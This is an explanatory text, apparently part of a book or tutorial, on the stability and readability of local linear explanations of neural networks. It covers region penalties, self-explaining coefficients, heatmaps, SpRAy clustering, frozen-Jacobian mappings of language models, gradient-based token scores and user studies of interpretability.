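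Cheng and colleagues also analyse how the number of groups affects stability in an idealised case. They assume that the true groups are known, that the outcome is exactly linear within each, and that a linear score selects the group. Let m be the winning group's lead over the runner-up at some input, σ the size of random noise added to the input, and B a limit on the size of the scores' coefficients. The theory gives a useful guarantee that the input stays in its group only if

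m > 2 × σ × B × √(2 × log(K − 1))

Going from 10 groups to 150 raises the required lead by half. If the groups are equal in size, the smallest coefficient guaranteed to be detected also becomes nearly four times as large. These are conditions for a guarantee, so they do not predict how often REALM's own groups or coefficients will change.

### Training for larger regions

Another way to get steadier coefficients is to train the network so that its regions are larger around the data. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, first tried to increase the distance from each training input to the nearest boundary directly. This is difficult to optimise, because only the nearest unit counts, so they instead add a penalty for every hidden unit or for those with the largest penalties:

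sum of the unit's squared coefficients + C × max(0, 1 − |value the unit receives|)

The first term discourages steep slopes, and the second pushes the unit away from its switching point. The setting C controls the balance between them.

The penalty is only a rough substitute for distance. In the two-neuron example at (0.9, 0.6), the second unit receives 0.3 and has coefficients of 1 and −1. With C = 1, its penalty is 2 + 0.7 = 2.7. If we halve the unit's weights and double its weight in the output, the penalty falls to 1.35, but the function and its regions stay the same.

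The penalty enlarged the regions in practice. Lee and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and measured the distance from each of 10,000 test images to the nearest boundary.

| Training | Accuracy | Median distance | Regions containing test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 10,000 |
| With penalty | 98% | 0.0092 | 9,986 |
| With stronger settings | 97% | 0.0297 | 8,523 |

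The coefficients are now steadier because they hold over a much larger region around each image. Nearly every image still has its own formula, though, so the number of coefficients has not fallen much. With the stronger settings, some regions contained similar-looking digits from different classes, such as 1 and 7.

The benefit was smaller in a large image network. Lee and colleagues could not compute exact distances for this network, so they searched near each photograph for the largest change in the gradient. The median of these changes fell by only 6%, and accuracy stayed about the same. In the digit experiment, an approximate version of the penalty roughly doubled the time per training step.

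A different penalty can reduce the number of regions. Picchiotti and Gori (2021), in *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network*, penalised the activity of hidden units in a small network trained to learn the rule "v1 and v3, or v2 and not v3" from ten on/off features, seven of them irrelevant. Without the penalty, the network solved the task with eight activation patterns, one for each combination of the three relevant features. The penalty reduced these to three. One pattern covered every case where the rule was false, and the other two matched the two halves of the rule. In the pattern for "v1 and v3", the coefficient of v2 was correctly zero.

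A network trained on the *Titanic* passenger data with the same penalty also had three patterns. Greater age raised the predicted chance of survival for women in first class and lowered it in the other two groups. Picchiotti and Gori note that larger problems could still produce too many groups, and that correlated features would make the coefficients hard to interpret.

### Networks that output their own coefficients

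A network can also be designed to produce a set of coefficients for each input and then use them to make the prediction:

f(x) = w_0(x) + sum over features k of w_k(x) × x_k

This looks like a linear model, but the weights are themselves the outputs of a neural network and can change with the input. The product rule from calculus gives the true slope for feature j:

slope of f = w_j(x) + slope of w_0 + sum over k of x_k × slope of w_k

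where every slope is with respect to x_j. The weight w_j(x) equals the true slope only if the remaining terms are zero or cancel out. In practice, this means that the weights must change very little near the input.

The two-neuron example shows that the weights can mislead. Near (0.9, 0.6), its output is 2 × x2 − 1. A network could produce the same output with w_1 = (2 × x2 − 1)/x1 and with w_0 and w_2 equal to zero. At (0.9, 0.6), the weights are then 0.22 for x1 and 0 for x2, which suggests that only x1 matters. The product rule gives the true slopes, which are 0.22 − 0.22 = 0 for x1 and 0 + 0.9 × 2/0.9 = 2 for x2, so only x2 matters.

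The products w_k(x) × x_k add up to the prediction, but completeness alone does not determine how to share the credit among features. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, prefer such weights to gradients because the weights directly build the prediction, while gradients are by-products of the calculation. This is a reasonable argument for using the weights to explain how the network arrived at its total, but it does not help someone who wants to know what would happen if a feature changed.

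*Self-explaining neural networks* pioneered this design. They multiply the weights by learned concepts rather than the original features. Lobet and Chiaromonte object that this leaves two things to interpret, the weights and the concepts. Their PiNets use features chosen by the user, such as pixels. Even so, a PiNet with an overly simple final stage classified images of toy shapes accurately, but its weights located the shapes hardly better than chance.

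The product rule also applies to REALM. In the basic version, the groups' shares depend only on which student units are on. The weighted coefficients are therefore true slopes when REALM predicts a quantity, except at boundaries where the prediction can jump. If the gate assigns the cases, the shares vary continuously with the features, so the prediction's slopes must also include the slopes of the shares.

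### A penalty for misleading weights

*Mesomorphic networks*, introduced in 2024, apply this design to the original features in tabular data. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks Using Local Fidelity Regularization* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) shows that nothing in the original training method makes the weights match the true effects. The method also penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values to encourage simple explanations, and the penalty can make the mismatch worse.

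Suppose the true formula is x1 + 3 × x2 and the input is (2, 4), so the output is 14. The true weights have a total size of 4, but a weight of 3.5 on x2 and zero on x1 gives the same output with a total of 3.5. The penalty is always lowest when all the weight is on the feature with the largest value, or on the intercept if every feature is smaller than 1.

Hammer and colleagues found this in a simulation where the output was 1 + x1 + x2 + x1 × x2 plus a little noise. The table shows the results at one test input. The lowest achievable error was about 0.01.

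| | True value | Original method | With fidelity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Slope for x1 | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Slope for x2 | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Mean squared error on test data | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

The original network predicted well, but its attributions assigned almost the whole output to the intercept, as if neither feature had any effect. The fidelity penalty corrected this with almost no loss of accuracy.

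Hammer and colleagues create artificial points between each training case and nearby cases with the same class or a similar outcome. Their penalty is the average squared difference between the network's output at these points and the prediction from the original case's weights. The weights therefore describe a straight line fitted over a neighbourhood, much like those of LIME and SmoothGrad, and may differ from the network's slope at the exact input. Penalising the squared difference between each weight and the network's gradient would be more direct, but they avoid this because it makes training computationally intensive and the gradient can be noisy.

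Using only neighbours with similar outcomes could leave some slopes undetermined. In the right region of the two-neuron example, all inputs with an output of 0.2 have x2 = 0.6. Points between them also have x2 = 0.6, so they can't be used to determine the slope for x2, and an intercept of 0.2 with both weights at zero would make the penalty zero. Including neighbours with a wider range of outcomes would reduce this risk.

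On simulated data with abrupt steps, the error in predicting how the output responds to small input changes fell from 3.95 to 0.13 with the penalty. LIME's error was 3.20 and SHAP's was 4.38, but they explained a different network, and SHAP does not estimate slopes. This error measure closely resembles the penalty, so a low score mainly confirms that the training worked. The methods usually differed little in how well they ranked the features.

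The penalty improved predictive accuracy only slightly, raising the average AUC across seven real data sets from 0.808 to 0.818. Ordinary logistic regression reached 0.820 with one fixed set of coefficients. The penalised network was clearly better than logistic regression on one data set, with an AUC of 0.855 against 0.825, and clearly worse on another, with 0.752 against 0.787. Comparing the two is therefore worthwhile before accepting coefficients that change from case to case. Backpropagation gives the true slopes of these networks too, so a user can check the weights against them at a sample of inputs before plotting the weights as effects.

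## Images, text and tables with many features

A bar chart of coefficients is easy to read for two features and manageable for the 35 in the FICO credit data. But a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 features, and a standard colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, because each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue. A language model splits text into words or parts of words, called tokens, and turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. We can still compute coefficients for inputs this large, but there are too many to read one at a time.

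### What goes wrong as features multiply

Plots with one axis per feature run out of space when there are many features. The exact formulas for the FICO network contain almost 260,000 coefficients. A parallel coordinate plot would draw them as 7,423 lines across 35 axes, and most of the lines would hide one another. For a colour photograph, a plot with axes one screen pixel apart would span 39 ultra-high-definition monitors.

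Individual features in images and text also lack a fixed meaning. Income means the same thing for every loan applicant, but the pixel in row 100 and column 80 may show fur in one photograph and sky in the next, so we learn very little from its average coefficient over many photographs. The coordinates of an embedding are even harder to interpret. In many language models, rotating all the embeddings and adjusting the weights to compensate would change every coordinate without changing any predictions.

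A third problem is that an effect can be spread over many correlated features. Suppose x2 in the two-neuron example is the average brightness of 100 neighbouring pixels. At (0.6, 0.9), x1 and x2 both have a coefficient of 1, so each of the 100 pixels has a coefficient of 0.01. A chart of the ten largest coefficients would show one long bar for x1 and nine tiny ones for pixels. x1 would seem to matter far more than the patch, although brightening every pixel in the patch has the same effect as raising x1 by the same amount.

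### Keeping only the largest values

The simplest remedy is to show only the top-ranked features. This discards the many small values, whose total may be large. In the patch example, the nine pixel bars represent only 9% of the effect of x2.

In *Delving Deep into Interpreting Neural Nets with Piece-Wise Affine Representation*, Chen, Saporta and colleagues (2019) ranked the pixels of 100 photographs by gradient times input, calculated at an intermediate layer of the image network VGG-19. They kept the top 30% of each photograph and set the rest to zero. The network's five most likely classes before and after this change overlapped by 35%, compared with 17% when they chose the pixels with Grad-CAM, which averages gradients over positions in the image. The exact contributions from gradient times input gave the better ranking, but they preserved fewer than two of the five classes on average.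 Some of the loss may come from the blanked-out areas themselves.

A ranking of pixels also omits the intercept. Chen and colleagues measured the intercept in three image networks and found that, at the early layers, it was about 60% to 100% of the class score, so the contributions added up to at most about 40%. Chen and colleagues interpret a large intercept as a sign that small changes to the image will not affect the score much. However, the intercept is constant only within a region, and regions in image networks can be tiny.

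### Grouping pixels into patches

Another remedy is to combine features into groups that a person can recognise, such as patches of an image or the tokens of a sentence. The coefficients of the 100 pixels in the patch example add up to 1, which is the correct slope for brightening the whole patch. The sum does not describe any other change, such as brightening half the patch and darkening the other half.

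Positive and negative contributions can also cancel within a group. If half the pixels in a patch contribute +5 in total and the other half contribute −5, the patch's sum is zero, just like that of a patch that has no effect on the output. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately distinguishes the two cases.

The Shapley value of a group of features depends on whether we group them before or after the calculation. Suppose the output is 1 when three on/off features are all on and 0 otherwise. Measured against a reference with all three off, each feature gets a contribution of 1/3, so the first two add up to 2/3. But if we treat those two as a single feature from the start, the pair and the third feature each get 1/2. Both sets of contributions add up to the full change in output, so a chart of grouped contributions should state which calculation it uses.

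Patches also depend on where the software draws their borders. In *SpecXAI*, Druc, Wooldridge and colleagues (2023) compared LIME's patches with several gradient methods on a few photographs. The results differed most for the background, which LIME ranked as much more important. They suggest this may be because greying out a whole patch creates an image unlike the training data, or because the background pixels have substantial slopes that cancel when the other methods multiply by the input. The comparison cannot show which method's result is more faithful.

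### Drawing a heatmap

A *heatmap* draws one value per pixel as a colour, in the pixel's original position. It works for thousands of features because readers look for shapes instead of reading numbers. Several drawing choices can change what they see.

A colour pixel has three slopes, so we first have to reduce them to one number. For example, a background pixel might have red, green and blue values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, with slopes of 3, −1 and −1.

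| Rule | Value in the heatmap |
|---|---|
| Largest absolute slope | 3 |
| Average slope | 0.33 |
| Sum of slope times value | 0 |

The pixel is bright under the first rule and blank under the third. Druc and colleagues saw the same effect in two image networks, where averaging over the colour channels made the background much more prominent than multiplying by the input did. They argue that averaging exaggerates the background's importance because the terms there cancel. That is right for contributions, but the terms cancel only at the pixel's present colour. Raising the pixel's red value by 0.1 would still raise the score by 0.3.

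It is better to show the sign of each contribution, using a colour scale with white at zero and different colours for positive and negative values. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a network to recognise smiling faces in photographs with a watermark in one corner. The watermark was usually bolder on the smiling faces, and the network learned to rely on it. In one photograph of an unsmiling person with a bold watermark, the mouth counted towards "not smiling" and the watermark counted against it. A map of only the positive contributions, like those Chen and colleagues draw, would show the mouth and hide the watermark.

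The range of the colour scale also affects which contributions are visible. Suppose one pixel contributes 10 and 500 others contribute 0.1 each. If full colour represents 10, each of the 500 pixels gets 1% of full colour and is nearly invisible, although together they contribute 50. Capping the scale at a lower value reveals them but hides how extreme the single pixel is. Software often scales each map to its own maximum, so a map of tiny contributions can look as intense as a map of large ones. To compare the maps of two images, we need the same scale for both.

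Even a well-drawn heatmap shows where the important pixels are but not which of their properties matter. Delzer and Bender also used microscope images of tissue from two hospitals, one of which produces pinker images. If a heatmap highlights a cell, the network may be relying on the cell's shape, which can indicate cancer, or on its colour, which indicates the hospital.

### Patterns instead of pixels

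We can also use the network's own coefficients to choose the groups. When a network or one of its layers has many outputs, its local coefficients form a matrix. The *singular value decomposition* splits this matrix into pairs of input and output patterns, each pair with a strength called the singular value. To apply the matrix to an input, we find how much of each input pattern the input contains, multiply by the strength, and add that much of the output pattern. If a few strengths are much larger than the rest, we can replace thousands of coefficients with the corresponding pairs of patterns.

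Druc and colleagues applied this to a network that predicts the aerodynamic drag of cars from their three-dimensional shapes. The top patterns highlighted the front, sides and roof. Most cars had a similar first pattern, while smaller groups of cars shared the next two.

A strong pattern may contribute little to the output if the input contains little of it. In a simpler network that reproduces images of rotated squares, the strongest pattern had a weight of 5 in the output and the second strongest had a weight of 25. Keeping only the strongest pattern would have discarded most of the square. When Druc and colleagues added constant terms to the units of this network, the intercept produced most of the square and the patterns only corrected its edges.

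### Clustering heatmaps

A person can inspect a few dozen heatmaps but not the thousands needed to check a whole data set. *Spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy) sorts them into groups. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced it to find networks that get the right answer for the wrong reason. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people. The method has four steps:

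1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class, usually with layer-wise relevance propagation, and reduce its resolution.
2. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours. The strength of the link between heatmaps h_i and h_j is exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖²/(2σ²)), where ‖h_i − h_j‖ is the distance between them and σ sets how quickly the strength falls with distance.
3. Use the eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links to give each heatmap a few coordinates, so that strongly linked heatmaps lie close together. A large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests that the clusters are distinct.
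4. Cluster the heatmaps by these coordinates and inspect examples from each cluster.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older type of image classifier, trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The heatmaps for horses formed four clusters. One highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings, and the other two highlighted a source tag in the corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. They confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag by editing the photographs. Removing the tag greatly weakened the score for "horse", and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

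SpRAy also revealed a problem in a neural network that manual inspection of heatmaps had missed. The network partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding that the software added to make each photograph square. For aeroplanes, this padding was usually plain blue, like the sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

The two source-tag clusters represent one strategy. SpRAy separates them because it compares heatmaps position by position, and the tag is in a different place in portrait and landscape pictures, so the number of clusters does not give the number of strategies. Reducing the resolution before clustering also discards information. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) reduces brain scans and their heatmaps to a resolution of 2 millimetres, so its clusters cannot reflect anything finer.

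Rare strategies are the hardest to find. On a set of handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red, Delzer and Bender found two clear clusters, one for colour and one for shape. They then tried more realistic sets of 1,000 images, in which the misleading feature nearly always matched the class. Only eight training images in each of the smallest groups broke the pattern, as did two images in the validation set. SpRAy had difficulty with such small groups and with complex features such as a person's gender, which depends on many details of a face. A lack of visible clusters is therefore weak evidence that a network has no bad strategies.

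Clustering contributions can also give different groups from clustering coefficients. In the two-neuron example, the coefficients form four points, one per region. With gradient times input, the contributions are (0, 0) throughout the left region and (−x1, x2) in the bottom region. The bottom-region input (0.1, 0.05) has contributions of (−0.1, 0.05), which are close to (0, 0). A clustering algorithm would probably put it with the left region, although its coefficients are (−1, 1) and the left region's are (0, 0).

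### Mapping cases by their formulas

Björklund, Mäkelä and Puolamäki (2022), in *SLISEMAP*, draw a map in which each case is a point and cases with similar local formulas lie close together. Their algorithm chooses the positions and fits the formulas at the same time. Each case i has its own formula, which has to predict the outputs of other cases too. Case j counts towards the fit with weight

W_ij = e^(−D_ij) / (sum over all cases k of e^(−D_ik))

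where D_ij is the distance between i and j on the map. The algorithm minimises the total weighted error, so it moves cases together if the same formula works for them. The user sets the overall size of the map. On a very small map, all the points are close together and share one formula. On a very large one, each case effectively has its own.

Björklund and colleagues first tested SLISEMAP on 99 random cases with four features, where the output was the largest of the first three. A standard map based only on the features showed a shapeless cloud, but SLISEMAP showed three clusters, one for each feature that could be the largest, and the formula in each cluster was that feature. The fourth feature had no effect on the map. If two features tie for the largest, the case fits equally well in two clusters, just as an input on the boundary between two regions fits both formulas.

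The next experiment used a network that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 3s. The local formulas were logistic regressions on the pixels, and the map had roughly four clusters. In one cluster, the coefficients mainly picked out the lower curve of the 3. In another, they compared pixels in the centre with those slightly below it. A few heatmaps of coefficients, placed on the map, therefore summarised how the network classified the whole set.

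The map discards the original features, so its axes have no meaning and only the distances matter. Nearby cases have similar formulas but may have very different outputs, and cases that share a formula need not look alike as images. The formulas are fitted, and with 784 pixel coefficients and a limited number of images, many formulas can fit a cluster about equally well. Björklund and colleagues can add a penalty that shrinks the coefficients, but the heatmaps still show one of several possible formulas.

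### A matrix for one piece of text

Most language models don't have linear regions, because they use smooth activation functions and multiply quantities that both depend on the input. Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, published in 2025, nevertheless writes a model's computation for one piece of text as a set of matrices, one per token. The method uses the fact that each nonlinear step in many models has the form A(x) × x, where A(x) depends on the input:

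- A *gated activation* multiplies a value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the value itself. The Swish function, for example, is z × 1/(1 + e^(−βz)), where β is a constant.
- *Normalization* divides an embedding by a measure of its overall size.
- *Attention* takes a weighted average of information from different tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens.

Golden runs the model on the text, records every factor A(x), and treats these factors as constants. The remaining steps are linear, so backpropagation through them gives a matrix J_i for each token. If the model has no constant terms, its output equals the sum of J_i × x_i over all the tokens, where x_i is the token's embedding. This output is an embedding, from which the model calculates the probability of each possible next token.

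Golden tested the method on Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, up to Qwen 3 14B (14 billion parameters), and on several others. The matrices reproduced the output with a relative error below 10^(−13), close to the limit of the computer's numerical precision. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, an earlier version of the paper, includes a compressed Llama model with 70 billion parameters and reports errors of about 10^(−6), because it used less precise arithmetic.

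The small error confirms the calculation, but a match at a single input doesn't show that the matrix is a good explanation. For any input x and output y, the matrix y xᵀ/‖x‖² maps x exactly to y, whatever model produced y. Golden's matrices differ from this one because they come from the model's own steps.

The matrices are enormous. In Llama 3.2 3B, each embedding has 3,072 numbers, so the matrix for each token has more than 9 million entries. Golden therefore splits them into singular patterns and measures how many matter with the *stable rank*:

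stable rank = (sum of the squared singular values) / (largest singular value squared)

A stable rank of 1 means the matrix has only one pattern. Over 100 short phrases, the stable rank for the first token averaged 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, so one pattern dominates that token's matrix. However, a matrix with a stable rank near 1 can still contain many weaker patterns. If one singular value is 10 and ten others are 1, the stable rank is only 1.1, but the weaker patterns might still determine which of two similar words comes next.

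Golden translated the patterns into words by finding the tokens with the most similar embeddings. Given the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The main output patterns corresponded to possible next words, such as "most" and "first". The input patterns corresponded to words in the text, such as "bridge" and "Marin", but also to words with no clear connection to the text.

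### Why the frozen matrix is not the gradient

The frozen matrix reproduces the output at one input, but it does not predict how the output changes as the input changes. For example, freezing the first factor of x × x at x = 3 gives the formula 3 × x, which correctly outputs 9 at that point. At x = 4, the formula gives 12, but the function gives 16. The formula's slope is 3, while the function's slope at x = 3 is 6 because both factors grow. Networks that output their own coefficients have the same problem, since those coefficients also change with the input. In a ReLU network, the coefficients don't change inside a region, so they equal the gradient there.

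If we replace each ReLU in the two-neuron example with Swish (β = 10), the output at (0.9, 0.6) is 0.2109. The first row of the table shows the coefficients we get by freezing the gates.

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen coefficient | 0.04 | 1.95 |
| True slope | −0.06 | 2.11 |

The two rows give opposite directions for the effect of x1. When x1 rises to 0.95, the output falls to 0.2080, as the true slope predicts, but the frozen formula predicts a rise to 0.2129.

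The difference can be much larger in a language model. Doubling every number in an embedding doesn't change the output of a normalization step, because the step divides by the embedding's overall size, which also doubles. The frozen version keeps the original divisor, so its output doubles. When Golden multiplied the ordinary gradient by the input to try to reproduce the model's output, the result was far from the actual output. The frozen matrix reproduces the output at one input, while the gradient describes how the output responds to small changes around that input, so neither can replace the other.

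Golden acknowledges that the frozen matrix can be extremely different a short distance from the input. He argues that this matters less for language because real inputs are always whole tokens, never points between their embeddings. But replacing "bridge" with "tunnel" produces a different token sequence, and the only dependable way to find out how the model would respond is to run it on that sequence.

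Golden also tested the matrices by changing the model's output with them. He took a matrix he had computed for "The Golden Gate" at a middle layer, applied it to a new text, and mixed the result into Qwen 3 8B's calculation. The model then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge". He gives only three such examples. A matrix with one dominant pattern also sends most inputs towards the same output, so the demonstration doesn't show that the matrix describes how the model responds to different inputs.

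### Scoring tokens with gradients

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, use the true gradient and reduce it to one score per token. They choose a quantity to explain, compute its slopes with respect to all the coordinates of a token's embedding, and take the length of that list of slopes:

influence of token t = √(sum of the squared slopes over the coordinates of token t)

This length is the largest rate at which the quantity can change when the token's embedding moves slightly in any direction. It does not depend on how we rotate the coordinates, which solves the problem of coordinates with no meaning of their own. The three versions of the method explain different quantities:

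- *Semantic Scope* explains the score of one chosen next token.
- *Temperature Scope* explains how strongly the model favours its most likely tokens over the rest.
- *Fisher Scope* explains the whole set of next-token probabilities. It finds the direction in which a small change to the model's final embedding would alter the probabilities most, and uses the slope in that direction.

Each needs only one backward pass, which took 0.027 seconds in one example, compared with 0.069 seconds to run the model.

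Each score is a length, which is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a token raises or lowers the quantity. When Liu and colleagues gave a model instructions about how to behave, the most influential token for the word "truthful" was "deceive". The score shows that "truthful" is sensitive to "deceive", but we would have to change or remove "deceive" to find out whether it makes "truthful" more likely.

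They tested the scores on 1,000 story passages and 1,000 translations from German to English. They set the embeddings of the highest-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token fell. The table shows the results for three of the 12 combinations of model and task. More negative values are better.

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B, stories | Qwen 2.5 3B, stories | Gemma 3 4B, translation |
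|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.19 | −1.39 | −1.34 |
| Gradient times input | −1.28 | −1.39 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.30 | −1.34 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.32 | −1.55 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.32 | −1.41 | −1.20 |

All the gradient methods did far better than a random order. The best Scope was significantly better than the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients was clearly better on translation with Gemma 3 4B. Most of the differences are small. For Llama 3.2 1B on stories, the best Scope beat gradient times input by 0.04, while gradient times input beat a random order by about 1. Liu and colleagues picked the best of three Scopes and the best of two older methods on the same passages they used for the significance tests, which slightly favours the Scopes.

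The result for Gemma depends on how the tokens are removed. Replacing them with a padding token instead of zeros gave Temperature Scope a score of −0.48 on translation and integrated gradients −0.42, reversing their order. With the padding token, a Scope was best or tied for best in all 12 combinations.

Semantic Scope, which is the length of the plain gradient, usually performed about as well as gradient times input and sometimes worse. The improvement therefore came mainly from explaining the whole set of probabilities instead of one token's score. This is surprising, since the test measures the probability of a single token. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that affect the whole prediction are also the ones its likely outcomes depend on.

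A gradient describes the effect of small changes, and removing a token is a large one. The tests show that gradients are still useful for ranking tokens, but not that a token with twice the score has twice the effect. Some scores may also reflect how the model works more than what the text means. Language models often give the first few tokens a lot of attention regardless of what those tokens are, and Liu and colleagues attribute some high scores for early tokens to this.

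### Can people read the pictures?

An accurate picture can still mislead the people who use it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Participants saw a model with either two or eight features, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. The models were designed to make practically the same predictions.

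Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. Seeing coefficients also made people worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information. If eight coefficients can distract people from an obvious error, a longer list is unlikely to help them find one.

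Experts have trouble reading these plots too. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists using two common tools and then surveyed 197 more. One tool drew the effect curves of an additive model, and the other drew SHAP plots. The researchers had planted typical problems in the data, such as missing values. Many participants trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Some took a polished chart as a reason to trust the model. The study had no comparison group without plots, so it shows that misreading is common but not whether the tools did more harm than good.

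A good test of a heatmap is whether it helps people predict what the network will do. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin and colleagues (2022) ran this test with about 1,150 participants, who studied photographs with the network's predictions and heatmaps, then guessed its predictions for new photographs shown without heatmaps. Several types of heatmap helped when the network relied on the background to tell huskies from wolves, and when it classified leaves by details that most people don't know. None helped with a harder task based on ImageNet photographs, where the network's mistakes were difficult to understand. One likely reason is that a heatmap can highlight the right animal without showing which of the animal's properties led to the wrong class, a limitation that the microscope images also illustrate.

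Kim and colleagues (2022), in *HIVE*, asked nearly 1,000 participants to judge whether an image network's predictions were correct. Some of the explanations they tested were heatmaps, and others compared parts of the photograph with training examples. Participants tended to believe predictions that came with an explanation, even wrong ones, and the explanations did not help them reliably tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Asking users whether they find a heatmap convincing is therefore a poor way to evaluate it. A better test is to have them predict the network's output on new cases and compare their accuracy with that of people who saw no heatmap.
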